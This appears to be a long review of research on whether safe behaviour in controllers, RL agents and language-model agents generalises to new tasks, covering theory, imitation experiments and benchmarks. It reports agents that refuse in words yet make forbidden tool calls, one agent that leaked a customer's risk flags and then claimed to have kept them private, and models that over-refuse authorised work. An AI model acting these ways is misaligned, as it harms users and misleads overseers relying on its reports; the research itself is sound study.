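The difference appears even when the state is a single number. Let $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t$ with $0<a<1$, let the cost be $qx^2+u^2$, and write the action as $u=-kx$, where the *gain* $k$ is the strength of the correction.

If $a=0.1$, nine tenths of any deviation disappears by the next step without control, so the ordinary controller needs to do little. For small $q$, the equation for $P$ gives a gain of about $aq/(1-a^2)$.

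An adversary does the most damage with a long, steady push in one direction, as long as $k$ is at most $a$. Under a constant push $w$, the state settles at $w/(1-a+k)$, so the cost per step, divided by $w^2$, is

$$\frac{q+k^2}{(1-a+k)^2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives $k=q/(1-a)$. This holds until $q$ reaches $a(1-a)$, where the correction cancels the whole deviation. A stronger correction would overshoot, and the adversary could exploit this by pushing left and right in turn, so the gain stays at $a$ from then on. For $a=0.1$, the two gains are:

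| Weight on deviation, $q$ | Ordinary gain | Safe gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |
| 0.50 | 0.033 | 0.100 |
| 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The safe gain rises to its maximum within the first 9 per cent of the range and then stops abruptly, while the ordinary gain rises gently throughout. At their steepest, the slopes are $1/(1-a)$ and $a/(1-a^2)$, so their ratio is

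$$\frac{1+a}{a},$$

which is 11 at $a=0.1$ and more than 2 for every $a$ below 1.

The ratio can be large because the ordinary map is nearly flat, even when the safe map is not steep. At $a=0.01$ the safe slope is only 1.01, but the ordinary slope is 0.01, so the ratio is 101. The ordinary slope is this small because a system that settles almost instantly hardly needs a controller.

When a task has more than one direction, the safe controller's gain in one direction can also depend on the user's weight for another. Suppose a craft moves north–south and east–west independently, with $a=0.1$ in both directions. If the user gives each direction a weight of 0.01, the safe gain is 0.011 in both. If the user then raises only the north–south weight to 0.08, the safe east–west gain falls to 0.0011. The worst disturbance now comes from the north or south, so the controller can correct less in the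 east–west direction without making the worst case worse. The ordinary east–west gain stays at 0.001 because the ordinary controller treats the two directions separately.

Some of the complexity comes from the choice of safe controller. Several controllers can achieve the same worst-case cost, and Slutzky and colleagues chose the one that the standard equations produce. Their proof shows that when a system splits into independent directions, as this one does, a controller that handles each direction separately does equally well in the worst case. That controller would still have the steeper slope, but its east–west gain would not change with the north–south weight.

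### What the theorem guarantees

For larger systems, the proof compares an upper limit on the steepness of the ordinary map with a lower limit on that of the safe map. Write $\lVert M\rVert$ for the largest factor by which a matrix $M$ can lengthen a vector. The upper limit is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}})\le 2\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert\,\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\,\big(1+2\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\big).$$

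The bound holds because substituting two different matrices into the right-hand side of the equation for $P$ gives results less than half as far apart as the matrices were. The solution $P$ therefore changes by at most twice as much as $Q$, which also limits how much the controller can change. Slutzky and colleagues consider this bound useful in its own right, because earlier ones were mostly local or implicit.

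For the lower limit, they use the one-dimensional formula for the safe gain in a single well-chosen direction. Combining the two limits gives

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\,\big(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\big)}\;\mathrm{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if the direction in which the system settles most slowly is also the one where actions have the most effect and are penalised least.

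The theorem needs three assumptions. The system must settle fast enough on its own, which means $\lVert A\rVert<0.26$ if $\lVert B\rVert$ and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ are both 1. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $D$ must be symmetric and commute with one another and with $R$, so that the system splits into independent directions. In the direction that determines $\alpha$, deviations must persist to some extent and disturbances must have an effect.

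In the one-dimensional example, $\alpha=1$ and the factor is $1/(6a)$. At $a=0.1$ it guarantees a ratio of at least 1.67, while the true ratio is 11. Most of the difference comes from the upper limit on the ordinary slope, which is 0.6, while the true slope is 0.10. Once $a$ exceeds 1/6, the factor is below 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the safe map is steeper, although at $a=0.25$ the safe map is still five times as steep.

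Shrinking $\lVert A\rVert$ can make the factor arbitrarily large, but the controller has the least to do when $\lVert A\rVert$ is small. For other systems, the evidence is numerical. Slutzky and colleagues generated 90 random systems without enforcing the assumptions, with $\lVert A\rVert$ as high as 0.7, and estimated both constants from thousands of sampled tasks in each system. The safe constant was consistently larger in both four and eight dimensions.

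### Three experiments with paired teachers

They then tested whether safe behaviour is harder to generalise. In each experiment, one student network imitated a teacher that acted safely and another imitated a teacher that ignored safety. The table gives average errors on training tasks and on unseen tasks.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
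| Linear system, whole controller | Safe | 1.21 | 1265.53 |
| | Ordinary | 13.21 | 14.16 |
| Linear system, single actions | Safe | 2.16 | 4018.10 |
| | Ordinary | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids risk | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Safe, handles risk | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Ordinary | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Ordinary | 15.77 | 16.93 |

For customer records, the error is the percentage of actions that did not exactly match the teacher's. In the other experiments, it is the squared distance from the teacher's output, divided by the squared size of that output and multiplied by 10,000, so an error of 100 means a typical deviation of 10 per cent. On new targets, the quadcopter student deviated from the ordinary teacher by about 5 per cent, from the risk-avoiding teacher by 12 per cent and from the risk-handling teacher by 14 per cent.

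**Linear system.** In the first version, the student received the matrix $Q$ for a ten-dimensional system and had to output the whole controller. It trained on 64,000 tasks and was tested on another 16,000. Slutzky and colleagues call this the infinite-sample case, because the student gets the exact controller for each training task instead of a few actions. The student that learned the ordinary controller did almost as well on new tasks as on old ones. The student that learned the safe controller fitted its training tasks more closely, but its error was about a thousand times larger on new tasks, where it typically deviated by 36 per cent.

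In the second version, the student trained on 800 tasks, then had to output a single action given $Q$ and a state. On new tasks, the safe student's typical deviation was 63 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the ordinary student.

The safe teacher was sometimes harder to imitate than the ordinary one, even on the training tasks. When students had to learn the whole controller in twenty dimensions, the training error was 187.80 with the safe teacher and 45.71 with the ordinary one. On new tasks, the errors rose to 1463.38 and 46.91, so the safe student's error still grew far more.

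In the quadcopter experiment on risk avoidance, the space contained 25 forbidden cubes, each 0.8 units wide, in the same places for every task. For risk handling, a second network learned to push the quadcopter with a force of up to 20 per cent of its weight, choosing the pushes that reduced the teacher's performance most. The student trained on two-second flights to 30 targets and was tested on 10 others at the same height. Slutzky and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight random seeds and kept only the runs in which both students fitted their training data almost perfectly.

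**Customer records.** The tasks used 30 templates for creating or updating records, 24 for training and 6 for testing. Some of the details to be entered were deliberately invalid. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with or without seven safety rules in its prompt. One rule required it to notify the user before saving personal data. Others required it to warn the user before entering something suspicious, such as a phone number without exactly ten digits or a due date before the start date.

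The student was the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. It never received the rules, so it had to infer them from the safe teacher's behaviour. On new templates, the error rose by about 1 percentage point with the ordinary teacher and by more than 9 with the safe one. This gap is much smaller than in the other experiments, but larger than the variation between runs.

### How much the experiments show

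The students of safe teachers clearly generalised less well. It is less clear whether this is because safety is more complex, and whether the students also became less safe.

Each student's error is measured against its own teacher, so a safe student's error could be larger only because its teacher's outputs are larger. The linear and quadcopter experiments avoid this problem by dividing the error by the size of the teacher's output. But this weakens the connection with the theorem, because the Lipschitz constant depends on scale. In the one-dimensional example, the safe gain for small $q$ is close to 11 times the ordinary gain, and its slope is steeper by the same factor. A student whose predictions of both gains were off by 5 per cent would have the same normalised error on each. The large gap in the table must therefore come from something other than overall scale, perhaps the abrupt bend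 in the safe gain or the way one direction's gain depends on another's weight.

Numerical error may also contribute. To find the safe controller, Slutzky and colleagues searched for the lowest worst-case cost at which the equations have a solution. In the one-dimensional example with small $q$, an error of 0.01 per cent in that cost changes the gain by about 3 per cent. Small errors in the search would therefore make the safe map look rougher than it is. A large network can memorise this roughness on its training tasks without predicting it on new ones. The experiments do not measure how much this matters.

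The cubes make learning harder for the quadcopter student because they are in fixed places, so the best route depends on the quadcopter's absolute position. Without them, the best action depends only on where the target is relative to the quadcopter. This does not explain why the student that learned risk handling had the largest error, since the pushes are equally strong everywhere. Its teacher was a neural network trained against an adversary, so the teacher's behaviour may be irregular because of how it was trained rather than because robust flight requires it.

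The measure is also a weak indicator of actual harm. Slutzky and colleagues fed the student states from the teacher's flight and compared its actions with the teacher's. They did not report how often a student flying on its own would enter a forbidden cube. A 12 per cent deviation might be harmless in open air but cause a crash next to a cube, and a student that copies the ordinary teacher perfectly is as unsafe as that teacher. The researchers reasonably avoided comparing rewards, because safety requirements change how much reward is attainable, but counting violations would also have avoided that problem.

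In the customer-records experiment, a warning counts as an error if its wording differs from the teacher's. The safe teacher sends more warnings, so some of its student's extra errors on new templates could be differences in wording. The student also had to learn the rules from examples, whereas a developer can put them in an agent's prompt. A model with 1 billion weights is very small by current standards, so the result may not hold for larger models that know more about what the rules are for.

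Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. All their students learn by imitation, and an agent that learns from the consequences of its own actions might generalise differently. Their theory covers risk handling but not risk avoidance, varies only the cost of deviations, not of actions, and leaves out errors from limited data on each training task. They regard the three assumptions as products of their proof technique, and want a version of the theorem whose factor is always greater than 1.

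They conclude that more training on a subset of the possible tasks may not be enough to make agents safe, and suggest looking for representations of tasks and safety requirements that simplify the relationship between them. The experiments fit this conclusion, but they don't show how much a larger and more varied subset would help. A steeper map may require more training tasks, but these might be enough if the developer can produce them. Covering the possibilities becomes impractical mainly when tasks vary in many ways at once. A symmetric ten-by-ten matrix $Q$ has 55 independent entries, so even 64,000 examples cover the possibilities sparsely. Instructions in ordinary language vary in many more ways.

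Testing an agent's safety in new situations on familiar tasks, and its competence on unfamiliar tasks, does not show whether it is safe on unfamiliar tasks. In the quadcopter experiment, a student could look nearly perfect on new flights to old targets but be much less accurate on the way to a new one.

### New surroundings for the same task

Most earlier evidence that safe behaviour transfers badly comes from agents whose surroundings change while the task stays the same. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019), an agent moves through a five-by-five grid with one goal square and one lava square. It earns +1 at the goal and −1 in the lava, and an episode ends without reward after fifty steps. Entering the lava counts as a catastrophe, while running out of time is an acceptable failure.

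The layouts differ but share the same rules and reward. The task stays the same even when the goal is in a new place, because the agent sees the goal in the image and always earns the reward by reaching the green square.

After training on 1,000 layouts, a standard deep Q-learning agent performed perfectly on those layouts but still entered the lava on some new ones. When it failed to reach the goal, it often hit the lava instead of running out of time. Averaging the value estimates of nine separately trained networks reduced catastrophes, and so did using a classifier to block actions it labelled dangerous. With more than 100 training layouts, however, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new layouts than the standard agent, perhaps because the classifier blocked too many harmless actions.

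Kenton and colleagues then used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to jump over lava to reach a coin. They trained agents on between 10 and 200 levels, and combining five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes on new levels. In the grid, the dangerous action comes immediately before the catastrophe, whereas in CoinRun the agent can no longer avoid the lava once it is in the air. It must therefore predict where a jump will end before making it, on a level it has never seen.

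For agents trained on ten levels, disagreement among the five helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead. It was less helpful for predicting one ten steps ahead, and less helpful again for agents trained on more levels. A warning one step ahead comes too late for an agent already in mid-air, although in other settings it might give a human time to intervene.

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) vary how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Their simulated agent recommends insulin doses and meals to people with diabetes. The task is always to keep blood glucose within a healthy range, but each patient's body reacts differently, and the agent cannot observe the characteristics that cause this.

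Suppose one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 30 mg/dL in one patient and by 60 in another. If both start at 200, three units bring the first down to a healthy 110 and the second to 20, far below 54, the threshold for severely low glucose. An agent that has learned a safe dose for patients like the first can therefore endanger the second by giving the same dose.

The benchmark covers eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits, three combinations of diabetes type and treatment, and three age groups, for 72 settings in total. Kwon and colleagues found that policies that kept glucose in range and risk low for the training patients often violated safety limits with new patients. This happened across all diabetes types, age groups and algorithm families. The algorithms limit average risk under the training conditions, so their guarantees do not extend to a patient who responds differently.

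They also tested a *shield*, a separate program that checks the policy's recommendations. It fits a prediction model to data from the new patient and discourages doses predicted to push glucose too low or too high. For two of the stronger algorithms, PPO-Lag and CPO, the shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14 per cent without retraining the policy. This suggests missing information about the patient caused part of the problem. But the shield also has a fixed emergency rule, which gives carbohydrates and blocks insulin when glucose falls below 60, so better predictions may not account for the whole gain.

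Slutzky and colleagues' students receive a complete specification of the new task but have trouble working out the safe behaviour. The diabetes agent faces a different difficulty because it cannot observe what has changed. The grid and diabetes studies also do not cleanly separate safety from execution. In the grid, the agents also reached the goal less reliably on new layouts. In the diabetes simulator, the reward and the safety cost both depend on predicted glucose, so an agent that controls glucose badly fails at both its task and safety.

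## Evidence from language-model agents

In the customer-records experiment, Slutzky and colleagues chose the templates their student trained on, so they knew which ones were new to it. Outsiders seldom know which tasks are new to a large language model, because developers rarely publish all their training data, so they can only infer that a task is unseen. Most researchers instead change the format, by giving a model tools and testing whether it still refuses requests that it refuses in conversation. Safety training has mostly taught models to refuse in text, so this tests whether they also refuse to act, though the task itself may be familiar.

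### The same request in chat and with tools

In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) varied only the tools available to each model. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same requests to transfer money, with and without a tool that could make the transfer. The same rules applied throughout and capped each transfer at 1,000 dollars. The experiment had 1,500 runs across both models and all conditions.

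Without the tool, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. Mistral did so in up to 18 per cent of cases, depending on the type of request, although according to the paper's abstract both models complied perfectly. With the tool, Llama attempted or made forbidden transfers for 63 per cent of plain requests and up to 85 per cent of more complicated ones. Mistral did so for none of the plain requests and up to 76 per cent of the more complicated ones.

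These effects are large, but they vary a lot and come from two older models and one kind of task. For example, when the request was presented as an emergency, Mistral broke the rules 18 per cent of the time with or without the tool.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used a broader set of 2,304 prompts from finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request has a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure to comply. Software checks every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected health data or omitting a required approval. The table gives percentages for 384 harmful requests per model, without the added pressure. The last column is calculated from the others.

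| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call, all requests | Forbidden call, if refused in chat | Forbidden call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 54 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 35 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 11 | 10 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 17 | 13 | 24 |

Gupta and colleagues emphasise the fourth column, which shows that between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests a model refused in chat led to a forbidden call once it had tools. In the last column, every model made forbidden calls more often on requests it had not refused. A refusal in chat is therefore some evidence of what a model will do with tools, but for Qwen it is very weak evidence.

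The fourth column counts changes in only one direction, so it cannot show whether tools make a model less safe overall. Mistral failed to refuse 56 per cent of harmful requests in chat but made forbidden calls for only 35 per cent. Command R and Gemma show the same pattern. Command R called a tool for only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden, so a lower rate of forbidden calls doesn't mean that a model judges actions more carefully than words.

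The prompts also differed in wording, since the chat prompts didn't mention tools and the others asked for specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the remaining failures to tools alone. A model may respond differently to two chat versions of the same request, so comparing reworded chat prompts would show how much of the difference comes from wording.

Compared with a neutral *system prompt* (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), one that stressed safety cut the share of refused requests that led to forbidden calls from 25 to 3 per cent in Gemma and from 37 to 11 per cent in Llama, but only from 63 to 39 per cent in Qwen.

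### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can also refuse and act in the same run. *AgentHarm*, an earlier benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), tests agents on harmful multi-step tasks in categories such as fraud and harassment. It scores refusals and completed harm separately. If an agent refuses in half of its runs and does harm in half, the scores don't show whether it did both in the same runs.

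In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 interactions set in six regulated fields. Most of the requests were for forbidden data, and the tools returned invented records. Even with a system prompt that stressed safety, the models made a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message in 219 cases, about 5 per cent of the forbidden requests under that prompt.

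GPT-5.2 was the model most likely to make a forbidden call while refusing in writing. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of its 266 written refusals (79 per cent) came with a forbidden call. The figure for Claude was 7 per cent. Software that monitors only what GPT-5.2 writes would therefore miss most of these calls.

Some of these cases are less contradictory than they seem. The scoring uses the last message, which comes after all the tool calls, so a model could open a record, identify it as confidential and then decline to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a violation because the query itself was forbidden. That is reasonable for patient records, but refusing after a forbidden query is a different fault from announcing a refusal and then acting against it.

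It is also hard to say which models were safer. With a neutral system prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80 per cent of interactions and the other five models in 21 to 33 per cent. But Claude made no tool call at all in 74 per cent of interactions. When only interactions with at least one call are counted, the rates for all six models fall between 11 and 24 per cent. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude did better mainly because it avoided using tools. However, making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request, so excluding those interactions also excludes many of the model's successes. Distinguishing good judgement from reluctance to act also requires knowing how often the model uses its tools when the request is permitted.

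### How much refusal training carries over

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, compared how often models used a tool that fetches web pages for harmful and harmless requests. They paired each of 296 harmful requests with a harmless request to summarise the same page. Seven small open-weight models fetched the page for 95 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests and, depending on the model, 8 to 90 per cent of the harmful ones. Three commercial models fetched it for 93 to 99 per cent of harmless requests and 21 to 44 per cent of harmful ones. Most of these models clearly distinguished between the two kinds of request when deciding whether to fetch the page.

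The researchers then trained models to refuse in plain text and measured the effect on tool calls. Harmful calls became less frequent, though they did not disappear, in the three combinations of model and training recipe that kept normal tool use on harmless requests. Because the researchers controlled the training, this is direct evidence that safety learned in text can transfer to actions. But each result comes from a single training run. The models had also trained on refusing the same harmful requests, so the experiment shows transfer to a new format but doesn't test transfer to new requests.

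A low rate of tool calls can also make a model look safer than it is. Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 8 per cent of harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer without fetching it for another 60 per cent.

One reason for partial transfer may be that tools weaken the internal signal behind refusal. As a model processes a prompt, it produces lists of numbers called activations. Gupta and colleagues averaged these lists separately for harmful and harmless chat prompts and took the difference between the averages as a "refusal direction". The further a prompt's activations lie along that direction, the stronger the signal. In four of their five models, the signal was weaker when the model had tools. In all five, a weak signal also helped predict forbidden calls. When a run with a forbidden call was compared with a run without one, the run with the call had the weaker signal 76 to 86 per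 cent of the time.

Restoring the signal to its chat level removed 13 to 34 per cent of forbidden calls in four models and 90 per cent in Gemma, mostly because the models stopped calling tools at all. Of the remaining calls, 80 to 96 per cent were still forbidden. Strengthening the signal enough to remove nearly all forbidden calls in Mistral and Llama also removed 87 to 90 per cent of their harmless ones. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than whether its action is safe, so simply training a model to refuse more strongly could make it useless for legitimate work.

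### Unsafe behaviour during ordinary work

Many harmful actions start with a harmless request. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents a real browser, file system and command line in an isolated environment. Some of the 356 tasks come from malicious users. In others, the user means well, but a simulated colleague tries to manipulate the agent, or the easiest way to finish the task is unsafe.

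In runs where the agent reached the risky part of the task, a language-model judge found unsafe behaviour in 49 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4 and 73 per cent with o3-mini, the lowest and highest rates among seven models. Between 35 and 49 per cent of runs ended before that point, often because the agent couldn't log in or navigate a website. As a share of all runs, the two rates are about 30 and 41 per cent. A more capable agent would reach the risky part more often, so it could do more harm overall even if its rate of unsafe behaviour in those runs stayed the same.

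Vijayvargiya and colleagues also used scripts to check for actual damage, such as a deleted file. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 had the highest rates of damage, at 49 and 52 per cent, while the other five models were at 32 or 33. Yet the judge had rated these two among the three safest. The judge also counts unsafe attempts that fail, so the other models may have attempted more harm but succeeded less often. The tasks had no chat versions for comparison, so these figures can't show whether the models are less safe as agents than in chat.

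The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes excluded malicious requests from their tests of data leakage. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 routine tasks, six designed by each institute. In one, an assistant schedules a meeting with another company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes it has to summarise also mention that its employer may sue the other company. The assistant should remind its colleagues of this without telling the other company.

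Each institute built its own testing software and ran every task ten times with each of three unnamed models. Between 15 and 58 per cent of runs were fully correct and fully safe, depending on the model, the task set and the software. This standard is strict because a single mistake fails the run. If a task had five independent safety criteria and the agent met each 90 per cent of the time, only 59 per cent of runs would be fully safe.

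Model B was the safest of the three, and its results are the most direct evidence on whether safety carries over between tasks. For each kind of criterion, the table gives the percentage of Model B's runs that met every criterion of that kind.

| Tasks | Testing software | Fully correct | Fully safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | Singapore | 58 | 100 |
| Singapore's six | Korea | 35 | 98 |
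| Korea's six | Singapore | 75 | 60 |
| Korea's six | Korea | 67 | 53 |

The model did Korea's tasks correctly more often than Singapore's, but handled data safely much less often on them. The same pattern appeared with both sets of software, so it probably doesn't result from how one institute built its test. An auditor who had used only the Singapore tasks would have considered the model almost perfectly safe. However, the Korean tasks may contain more opportunities to leak data, and nobody outside the developer knows which country's tasks are closer to the model's training.

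Agents sometimes failed even when they had recognised the rule. In one refund case, the agent reasoned that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags. It then included them in a message to the customer and later reported that it had kept them private.

### Refusing permitted work

An agent that never acted would score perfectly on most measures of forbidden actions. In conversation, *over-refusal* means rejecting a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Over-refusal is harder to identify in agents, which may leave a permitted task unfinished through either excessive caution or lack of skill.

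Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, separate how risky a task looks from whether the agent has permission to do it. They write four versions of every task, with the same tools and a similar workflow:

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Looks routine** | Complete it | Stop |
| **Looks risky** | Complete it | Stop |

An agent may learn whether it should carry out a request only after it has started work. Suppose a user asks it to "wipe the customer database", and its tools show that the database is a test copy the user owns. The agent should go ahead, even though the request sounds risky. If another user asks it to "tidy up some old records", and the tools show that these are live records belonging to another team, the agent should stop.

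These two versions are the most informative because appearance and permission conflict. An agent that judged by appearances would get both wrong, one that was cautious about everything would stop at both, and a careless one would complete both. The authorised task that looks routine tests competence.

Yang and colleagues start with a harmful task and have a language model write three variants: the same task disguised as routine work, the closest permitted task, and that permitted task with alarming language added but no change to what it involves. The benchmark contains 1,000 of these four-task families. The table gives percentages for some of the 17 systems tested.

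| System | Risky-looking, authorised: completed | Routine-looking, unauthorised: safe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7 | 99.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4 | 99.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7 | 99.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.1 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, "uncensored" | 90.2 | 66.4 |

GPT-5.5 blocked almost every unauthorised action but left more than 70 per cent of the authorised tasks unfinished. Kimi K3 was just as safe and completed twice as many, so GPT-5.5's extra caution brought no measurable benefit in this test. The "uncensored" version of Qwen completed 90 per cent of the authorised tasks, which suggests that the standard version has the skill for most of them and fails because it is too cautious. With that caution removed, however, about a third of the disguised harmful tasks were no longer handled safely.

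Over-refusal also depends on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 completed 28.1 per cent of the authorised tasks in the Codex harness and 36.6 per cent in OpenClaw, which encourages the model to keep using tools until it finishes. Safety was about 99 per cent in both.

These are completion rates, so the unfinished tasks include ordinary mistakes as well as refusals. An agent also gets little credit for stopping to check with the user, which might be sensible when an authorised request contains deliberately alarming language. A language model rates each run from 0 to 3, and 2 or more is a pass. Human raters came within one point of the model's helpfulness score in 91 per cent of comparisons, but a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

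An agent can become more useful without an equal loss of safety. Yang and colleagues trained a separate model with 14 billion weights to revise an agent's reasoning before each action, using what the agent has learned so far about the task. With this model, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8 per cent of the risky-looking authorised tasks and remained just as safe on the routine-looking unauthorised ones, but its safety across all four versions fell from 99.4 to 95.5 per cent. Averaged over ten systems, completion of the authorised tasks rose by 18.2 percentage points and safety on the unauthorised ones by 5.4.

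The test used different task families from the training set, so its tasks were new to this model. But the researchers built both sets around the same contrast between appearance and permission. The improvement shows that the model can apply this distinction to new examples, but not that it would do as well on tasks designed by other people.

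## Methods for keeping an agent within limits on unseen tasks

Training a model to recognise permission can make violations rarer, but it sets no limit on how many may occur. Constrained reinforcement learning writes the limit into the problem. Besides a reward $r_\theta$ for task $\theta$, each step has a cost $c$, such as 1 for every plate a robot breaks. Write $J(\pi,f)$ for the expected total of a function $f$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The agent has to solve

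$$\max_{\pi}\;J(\pi,r_\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi,c)\le\kappa,$$

where the threshold $\kappa$ is the highest expected cost allowed. Many algorithms turn the limit into a price $\lambda\ge 0$ for each unit of cost. The agent maximises $J(\pi,r_\theta)-\lambda J(\pi,c)$, and the algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the cost is below.

Suppose a short route past a shelf earns a return of 10 but breaks a plate 30 per cent of the time, while a longer route earns 6 and breaks nothing. If the agent may break at most 0.1 plates per episode on average, the best policy takes the short route in one episode out of three, for an average return of 7.3. The two routes score equally when the penalty for each broken plate is 4/0.3, or about 13.

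Now suppose the user names a more urgent task, in which the routes earn 100 and 60. The same limit now requires a penalty of about 133 per plate. A fixed penalty of 20 per plate would keep the robot off the short route in the first task but not in the second. The right penalty usually changes with the task, even when the limit can stay the same, which is a good reason to keep the limit separate from the reward.

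The limit applies only to the average across episodes. A robot limited to 0.1 broken plates per episode could break one plate every ten episodes, or a hundred plates in one episode out of every thousand.

### Learning a shared limit from demonstrations

Users leave many limits unstated, such as not breaking the plates while making toast. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) infers such limits from experts who carry out several tasks in the same environment. If an expert passes up an easy reward, the behaviour that would have earned it is probably forbidden. The method assumes that the reward for each task is known and that all the tasks share the same physics and limit.

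The method is a game between a *constraint player*, which proposes a cost function, and a learner, which trains one policy $\pi_k$ for each of the $K$ tasks:

$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\;\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K\ge 0}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[J(\pi_k^{E},\,r_k-\lambda_k c)-J(\pi_k,\,r_k-\lambda_k c)\Big],$$

where $\pi_k^E$ is the expert's policy for task $k$. In the kitchen, the learner might begin by cutting past the shelf. The expert never does this, so the constraint player puts a cost on the floor beside the shelf. The learner then finds the best policy that respects this cost, the constraint player looks for a remaining difference, and so on. Each task has its own price $\lambda_k$, so the same cost function can restrain a robot whose rewards are large in one task and small in another.

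With a single task, the game can produce a limit that forbids too much. Learning algorithms usually add some randomness to the policy, so the learner sometimes strays into any state it can reach. An expert making toast never opens the fridge, so the constraint player can penalise the learner but not the expert by forbidding the fridge. The resulting robot makes toast safely but cannot fetch milk. Adding a demonstration of fetching milk corrects this, because the algorithm considers only cost functions under which all the experts stay within the limit.

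Kim and colleagues tested learning constraints from demonstrations with a simulated ant in a maze. The ant could walk through the walls, at a penalty of 1 per step. The learner was given the ten goals and demonstrations for each, but not the walls. A constraint learned from one goal included walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the highest penalty in each place, didn't work either. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls. The test used the same ten goals as the demonstrations, so it doesn't measure safety on a new task.

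There are two theoretical conditions for new tasks. The strict one identifies the cost function exactly, up to scale, and requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. The four-room maze has 104 squares and four actions, so it would need 416 experts. Each expert must also be optimal and must be giving up reward because of the limit, since an expert that would gain no reward by breaking a rule provides no evidence about it.

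The weaker condition requires only that the training and test tasks come from the same distribution. The number of demonstrated tasks needed then grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate cost functions and the inverse square of the allowed error. If there are enough tasks, a policy that respects the learned limit has an average true cost on new tasks nearly as low as the expert's. This average can be low even if the policy commits a serious violation on a rare task.

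The method transfers only the limit, so the agent still has to solve a constrained learning problem on each new task. Lindner and colleagues took a more cautious approach the same year. They treated everything the experts did not do as unsafe and restricted the agent to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour. Their method can be used without knowing the experts' rewards, but an agent confined to old behaviour may be of little use on a new task.

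### Refining a safe policy on the test task

An agent that learns by practising on the new task also has to be safe while it practises. Early guarantees for meta-learning under constraints only limited average violations, so an agent could meet them and still behave dangerously on one task. For example, *A CMDP-within-online framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) bounds the constraint violations averaged over a series of tasks, and the bound is tighter when the tasks are similar.

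Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, guarantee safety on the test task itself, with high probability. Their agent trains in a simulator, where violations do no harm. It samples many tasks and keeps a smaller set of reference tasks, chosen so that almost any new task from the same distribution is close to one of them. For each reference task, it learns a nearly optimal policy and records that policy's expected reward and cost. It also learns one *safe policy* $\pi_s$ whose cost stays below the limit by a margin $\xi$ on every task.

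At test time the agent does not know which reference task the new one resembles. It proceeds as follows:

1. It selects the stored policy with the highest recorded reward as a candidate, $\pi_l$.
2. At the start of each episode it chooses at random between the two policies, running $\pi_l$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_s$ otherwise. At first $\alpha=0$.
3. It compares the average reward and cost it observes with the values the records predict. If they differ by more than chance can explain, it discards the candidate and tries the next.
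4. If they agree, it raises $\alpha$ and continues until it runs the candidate almost all the time.

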